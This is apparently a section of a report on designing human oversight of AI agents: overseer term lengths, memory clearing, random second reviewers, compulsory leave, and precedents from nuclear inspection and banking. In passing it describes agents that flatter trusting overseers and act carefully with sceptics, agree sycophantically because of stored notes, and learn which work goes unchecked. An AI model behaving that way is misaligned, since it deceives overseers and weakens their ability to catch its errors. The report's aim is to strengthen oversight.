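A firm that suspects its agent has adapted too closely to an overseer can replace the overseer, clear the memory or switch to another model. Each option removes something different.

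| What has adapted | After a change of overseer | After clearing the memory | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes about the overseer | Stay, but fit the newcomer less well | Gone | Stay |
| Flaws copied from approved work | Stay, but the newcomer may notice them | Gone, if the agent can't reach the old files | Mostly stay |
| Responses to how the overseer writes | Change with the person | Return in the next conversation | May change |
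| Weights trained on one user | Stay, unless the newcomer gets another version | Stay | Gone |
| Learned responses to types of people | Depend on whether the newcomer is the same type | Stay | Gone, though the new model may have its own |

Changing the overseer probably reduces agreement based on a personal profile, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the wrong person had little effect. The reduction may not last, because the agent will start collecting notes on the new overseer. Some inappropriate agreement may also remain. In the same study, a long conversation with a different person still raised it by about 2 percentage points.

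The newcomer may also not read the inherited notes closely enough to find the mistakes in them. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 2,870 proposed changes involving the files in which software developers keep standing instructions for their agents. More than 70% of the changes to those files got no substantive review, and the three AI reviewers that the researchers tested found less than 4% of the problems that people had raised. An agent's memory serves much the same purpose as these files, so a firm shouldn't assume that a new overseer or the agent itself will find the bad notes.

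A model that has learned to treat types of people differently poses a harder problem. Suppose it flatters trusting overseers and is careful with sceptical ones. If a sceptic takes over from a trusting colleague, the agent's conduct improves on the day of the change, and the sceptic concludes that it was fine all along. The sceptic would have to read the earlier sessions to discover the problem. The firm could also give the agent the same task several times, with notes about the old overseer, with notes about the new one, and without notes, and compare the results.

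Hiding the reviewer's identity from the agent would also help. Williams and colleagues point out that a model in training usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge its answers, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. An agent that has no information about who will check a piece of work is similarly limited. Hiding the reviewer's identity wouldn't prevent the drift in the accounting example, because that drift depends only on what the accountant has approved.

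Clearing the memory can do more harm than good. In the accounting example, an agent that lost its notes and old files would go back to producing 200 flaws a quarter.

| Flaws that get through in the second quarter | Memory kept | Memory cleared |
|---|---|---|
| **Same accountant** | 65 of 90 | 90 of 200 |
| **Colleague with the opposite strengths** | 16 of 90 | 90 of 200 |

Clearing the memory would raise the accountant's catch rate from 28% to 55%, but 25 more flaws would get through. A firm that judged its oversight by the catch rate alone would therefore choose the worse option. Keeping the memory and bringing in the colleague gives by far the best result here, because the first accountant has already removed most of the calculation errors from the work the colleague checks.

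Experiments confirm that withholding memories from a model can make it less helpful. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a stored belief might distort an answer. The median failure rate was about 98%. This is much higher than the rate in ordinary use would be, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if even one of three answers was bad. They then showed models only the memories that closely matched the question. The strictest setting cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, which made the memory nearly useless. Having another model choose the relevant memories interfered much less with the use of helpful ones, but it left sycophancy almost unchanged.

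Better notes may avoid this trade-off. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries that covered both sides of the conversation, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41% to 13%. The models also did slightly better on a separate test of recall. The summaries had no way to resolve contradictions that built up over time, so they might work less well after six months than after a few conversations.

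An overseer can also help simply by admitting mistakes. In conversations where the assistant challenged the user's mistake, sycophancy with Mem0 was 42% if the user held firm and 7% if the user admitted the error. An accountant who realises they gave the agent a wrong rule should therefore tell it so plainly, because correcting the affected entries may leave the rule in its notes.

Switching to another model can greatly change how often an agent agrees when it shouldn't. With no profile, the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested had inappropriate agreement rates from 0.2% to 48%, a much larger difference than the average effect of adding a profile. But a model that does well in one test may do badly in another. GPT-5.2 had the lowest sycophancy rate in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, and it is also the model that went from 6% to 41% when it used Mem0's notes. A new model would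 read the old model's notes too, so a firm that switches because its agent has become too agreeable should correct the notes first.

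## How long should one overseer stay, and who else should look?

A firm that replaces its AI agent's overseer too often never has anyone who knows the agent well. If it waits too long to replace the overseer, that person may have stopped looking closely, or the agent's errors may be mostly ones that this person misses. The firm can also keep one overseer and have other people check some of the work.

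### When to change the overseer

Suppose an accountant's catch rate in month m of overseeing the accounting agent is:

catch rate = 0.80 − 0.30 × (1/2)^(m − 1) − 0.02 × (m − 1)

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how the share of errors caught changes over time for people who oversee AI agents. An accountant who knew the agent perfectly and never lost focus would catch 80% of its errors. A newcomer starts 30 percentage points lower, and that gap halves every month as they learn where the agent goes wrong. Fading attention lowers their catch rate by 2 points a month.

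The firm should care about the average over the whole term, because each new accountant starts again at 50%.

| Length of term | Catch rate in the last month | Average over the term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 months | 70.3% | 62.9% |
| 7 months | 67.5% | 65.5% |
| 8 months | 65.8% | 65.5% |
| 9 months | 63.9% | 65.3% |
| 12 months | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 24 months | 34.0% | 54.5% |

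The average catch rate peaks at 65.5% with an eight-month term and is nearly flat from seven months to nine. The accountant is at their best in month four, but replacing them as soon as they begin to slip would be a mistake, because they are still far better than a newcomer. The general rule is to change the overseer when the current month's catch rate falls below the average of the months before it. Here that happens in month nine, as month eight is still just above the average.

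An approximation shows what determines the best term. A newcomer's monthly shortfalls (30 + 15 + 7.5 + …) add up to about 60 points. Call this total L, and let d be the number of points lost each month to fading attention. Over a term of T months, the average catch rate is roughly:

80 − L/T − d(T − 1)/2

This is highest when T = √(2L/d), which here is √60, or about 7.7 months. Because of the square root, L would have to be four times as large to double the best term.

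If a better handover halved the newcomer's initial shortfall to 15 points, the best term would drop to five months and the average would rise to 70.2%. Most of that gain would come from the handover, since the average would reach 69.3% even if the firm kept its eight-month terms. If instead attention faded half as fast, the best term would be 11 months.

The firm doesn't need to find the exact peak, because in the original example any term from five to twelve months comes within about 1.5 points of the best average. The peak would also be hard to find. If the firm planted 50 errors a month to measure the accountant's catch rate, chance alone could easily put the result off by 7 points.

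The formula's most doubtful assumption is that each new accountant arrives with fresh attention. If their trust in AI carries over from other agents, the firm should change accountants as rarely as possible. The formula also assumes that the agent stays the same. If the firm plans to change accountants, it loses least by doing so when the developer replaces the model, because some of the old accountant's knowledge will be out of date by then.

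### Errors that one person never sees

Even an attentive accountant will never notice some errors. Suppose the agent's notes contain a wrong rule about travel costs that stays until someone spots it. Reviewers look through the notes four times. Each reviewer would never notice 30% of such flaws and has a 50% chance of catching any other flaw on each look. These numbers are illustrative too.

If the same person does all four reviews, the chance that they find the flaw is:

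0.70 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 66%

If four people do one review each, each has a 35% chance of finding it. With independent blind spots, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.65⁴ = 82%

Colleagues probably share some of their blind spots, though. Let k be the share of flaws that none of the four can see. If each person is still blind to 30% of flaws overall, and their other blind spots are independent, the chance of finding the flaw is:

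(1 − k) × [1 − (1 − 0.35/(1 − k))⁴]

| How much of each person's blind spot all four share | Flaws nobody can see (k) | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82% |
| One third | 10% | 77% |
| Half | 15% | 75% |
| Two thirds | 20% | 72% |
| All | 30% | 66% |

If the reviewers share half their blind spots, nearly half of the gain disappears. A firm may therefore do better with one reviewer from another profession than with three more accountants.

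It also doesn't need many people. If the reviewers' blind spots are independent, two people who each do two reviews find 77% of flaws. If the regular accountant does three reviews and a colleague does one, they find 75%, which still achieves more than half of the gain from using four people.

This benefit applies only to flaws that last long enough for several people to review them. If a flawed entry gets one review before it goes into the books, the reviewer has a 35% chance of catching it, whoever they are. Eight-month terms are also slow to bring in a second reviewer. If the accountant reviews the notes every month, any flaw that appears in the first five months of their term gets all four reviews from the same person.

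### Term limits for nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to balance knowledge against fresh eyes since 1978, when it began stationing inspectors at nuclear plants full-time. These resident inspectors watch one site every day, so they are more like AI overseers than restaurant inspectors are. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) describes how often the agency changed its mind in the first two decades, and the agency has changed it again since.

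| Date | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To keep inspectors objective |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover, at a time when moving house was expensive |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves were likely to drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
| Late 1990s | 7 years | To save money, at first as a trial |
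| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty in filling posts |

The 1984 change followed an audit by the General Accounting Office, which checked federal agencies' work for Congress. The audit found that inspectors typically took one to two years to get to know a plant. A three-year limit would have left them only a year or two of work at full proficiency.

Many inspectors stayed for much less time than the limit allowed. In November 1997, junior resident inspectors had been at their current plant for an average of 1.4 years, and senior ones for 2.1 years. About 22% of all resident inspectors had left the programme in the previous financial year, twice the rate of three years earlier. Many plants therefore had an inspector who was still learning.

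None of these changes seems to have been based on a measurement of whether inspectors find less the longer they stay. Callan writes that the five-year limit appears to have helped keep inspectors objective, but gives no figures. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the order raising the limit to ten years, gives staffing as the reason. It also tells the agency's staff to assess the effect later, but only on recruitment and retention. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) also supported the longer limit because having to move every seven years made the posts hard to fill.

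The NRC's experience is therefore better evidence of the burden term limits impose than of what they achieve. Much of that burden also comes from moving house, which an accountant who switches to another AI agent doesn't have to do.

According to the agency's inspector general, NRC OIG (2025), staff argued that existing safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity under the longer limit. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* describes several of these safeguards. Where practicable, a manager watches each inspector at work at least once a year, and the inspector's annual review must cover their objectivity. Managers consider, for example, whether the inspector independently verifies information from the plant. Resident inspectors also spend at least one week a year inspecting another site.

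A firm could copy all of this with little staff time. A manager could sit with the accountant for a morning to see whether they open the supporting files, and the accountant could spend a week a year overseeing another agent. But safeguards like these are easy to drop when staff are scarce. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that the NRC missed its target for "objectivity through diverse experience" in 2025 because of a government shutdown.

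Exceptions can also weaken a limit. The inspector general found that from 2024 the NRC had one document with a strict seven-year limit and another that allowed exceptions, some for efficiency. The agency resolved the contradiction by dropping the strict version.

### Overlapping terms

The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), which covers inspectors at certain nuclear fuel plants, typically has a new inspector work alongside the outgoing one for about three months. Under the program, inspectors should also normally stay at least four years and not return to the same plant.

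A three-month overlap adds 2.5% to the staff time for a ten-year term, but it would add 38% to an eight-month term. A one-week overlap is more realistic for the accounting agent and would add about 3%. If that week halved the newcomer's initial shortfall, it would raise the average catch rate by nearly 4 percentage points. The firm could have the newcomer review a sample of the agent's work alone before the overlap begins, to limit how many blind spots the outgoing accountant passes on.

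### Two weeks away from the desk

Banks can have someone new look at an employee's work without replacing the employee. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025), banks should keep employees in sensitive positions, such as those who can send wire transfers, away from work for at least two consecutive weeks while a colleague does their work. During the absence, the bank cuts off the employee's remote access and doesn't let anyone carry out instructions from them.

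The Federal Reserve reasons that most embezzlers must be constantly present to hide their fraud. For example, someone who covers a missing sum by moving money between accounts has to keep moving it. This is plausible, but the guidance includes no figures on how much fraud comes to light when employees are away.

An accountant who oversees an AI agent should spend the two weeks away during a month-end close. The Federal Reserve wants the absence to last long enough for all pending transactions to clear, and a stand-in who covers two weeks in the middle of the month might have little to check. The ban on instructions from the absent employee is also harder to enforce with an agent, because its notes may contain months of the accountant's instructions. The stand-in should read those notes and rerun a few tasks on a copy of the agent that doesn't have the notes.

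Compulsory leave is best at exposing problems that depend on what the absent person does each day. A stand-in would soon notice if the accountant had been correcting the same error by hand every morning without telling anyone, or approving entries that nobody else would accept. A wrong rule in the agent's notes stays in place without anyone's daily attention, so it could easily go unnoticed for the whole fortnight.

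If the firm did this every year, the stand-in would cover about 4% of the accountant's time. The accountant would come back with their knowledge intact, so leave is much less disruptive than a permanent change. Small banks may rotate assignments instead. Managers may grant exceptions, but they have to document them and tell the internal auditors.

### Second reviewers chosen at random

A firm can also keep the accountant in place all year and have a randomly chosen colleague recheck some of the work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, suggests such checks in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist gives sampling 10% of decision logs as an example.

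In the earlier example, the agent got 40 of 1,000 entries wrong and the accountant missed 10 of them. A random 10% sample would contain, on average, one of those 10, and about a third of the time it would contain none. If a wrong rule had affected 20 entries, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one, and a reviewer who recognised the error could trace the rest. Random samples will therefore usually miss an isolated mistake, but they are good at exposing repeated ones, including entries that an accountant keeps approving in return for favours.

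The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that sampling usually finds an error only after it has done harm, and that it doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled. It recommends checking more of the decisions that are high-risk or that the system made with low confidence. Some of the sample should still be random, or an agent with memory could learn which entries are never checked. The NRC similarly tells its fuel-plant inspectors to spend at least 50 hours a year on site during nights, weekends and holidays, and to avoid a predictable pattern.

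Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, uses several levels of review for an agent that handles its IT requests. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agent deals with 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. A designated reviewer audits a selection of these biweekly. An engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10%. But if the same reviewer always does the audits, that person will get used to the agent as well.

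A second person has to review any action that the firm can't undo, such as a large payment, before it happens. The EDPS distinguishes between sequential review, in which one person checks another's decision, and parallel review, in which neither knows what the other decided. Parallel review should catch more errors, because a reviewer who sees a colleague's approval may rely on it instead of checking.

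The EU's AI Act requires at least two people to confirm the results of certain biometric identification systems. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, suggests that improving the group's judgement would take a third person, since two are nearly always too few to pool their opinions usefully. That makes sense if they vote, but if either of them can stop an action, two people can catch considerably more than one. With the illustrative numbers above, two independent reviewers would catch 58% of flaws instead of 35%. They would also raise more false alarms, wrongly flagging about 4% of sound entries if each reviewer alone flags 2%.

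### Current advice on rotating AI's overseers

Some guidance on AI oversight recommends rotation, but based on arguments rather than trials. The EDPS's checklist includes rotating operators "across tasks to avoid habituation" but cites no evidence that this works. The advice is also ambiguous, because an accountant who moves from invoices to payroll has changed tasks but may still be overseeing the same agent.

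The EDPS's 2025 paper gives a different reason for rotation. It says that limited terms or rotation in supervisory roles could make people more impartial, an idea it credits to Laux. But Laux applies this only to auditors and others who check how well an AI system and its overseers perform. If developers can choose their own auditors, an auditor may go easy on them to get hired again. Laux also expects rotation to make auditors less competent, because they have less time to build experience, and so proposes only some rotation, with a minimum standard of competence.

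This argument is reasonable for auditors who depend on a client for repeat business, but it isn't evidence about an employee who has grown used to an AI agent. Even for financial auditors, the research results are mixed.

Banks are getting similar advice. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, consultant Leigh Coney recommends rotating AI reviews among teams, appointing a different "AI skeptic" each week, and occasionally bringing in outside experts. Coney argues that outsiders lack the familiarity that makes people complacent. The article mentions no trial of these measures.

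In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects reviewers to be independent and have a manageable caseload, and expects organisations to log every time a reviewer overrules the AI. It also suggests testing reviewers with deliberately misleading information, but the document doesn't mention rotation.

Both the EDPS and Coney recommend planting errors. The EDPS gives the example of airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and tells screeners whether they spotted them. Planted errors have an advantage over rotation because they keep people alert and also let a firm measure whether its new overseers catch more errors than its old ones.

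### Matching the arrangement to the risk

| Main risk | Arrangement that suits it | Cost in staff | Effect on accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer stops looking closely | Fixed terms, if newcomers catch more planted errors | A learning period in every term | Errors near a change are hard to pin on anyone |
| The overseer and the agent share a wrong rule | A lasting overseer, with random second reviewers from other backgrounds | A small share of several people's time | One person stays responsible |
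| Someone is hiding a problem that needs daily upkeep | Compulsory leave | About 4% for two weeks a year | The stand-in needs the authority to reject work |
| The overseer and the agent trade favours | Random assignment from a large pool | Many people who know the agent | Nobody sees the whole picture |
| A single mistake would be irreversible | Two separate approvals in advance | Roughly double the review time | Each may rely on the other |
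| Knowledge leaves with the overseer | Overlapping terms | About 3% for one week in eight months | The successor may defend old decisions |

For an ordinary accounting agent, a long-term overseer with random second reviewers is probably the best place to start. This keeps the accountant's knowledge, brings in other people within weeks instead of months, and leaves one person clearly responsible. The firm can extend the accountant's term as long as their catch rate on planted errors doesn't fall.

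Random assignment makes more sense where the overseer could gain a lot by ignoring problems, but it leaves nobody in charge of the agent's instructions and notes. To avoid this, the firm could have one accountant maintain the instructions and correct the notes for as long as they stayed, while a changing group of colleagues approved the entries. The accountant who shaped the agent's habits would then no longer judge the results.

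Every added reviewer also reduces what the firm saves by using an agent. Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school gave American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, after which a person spends 11 hours verifying them. If a task needs that much checking to be safe, it may be cheaper to have a person do it.
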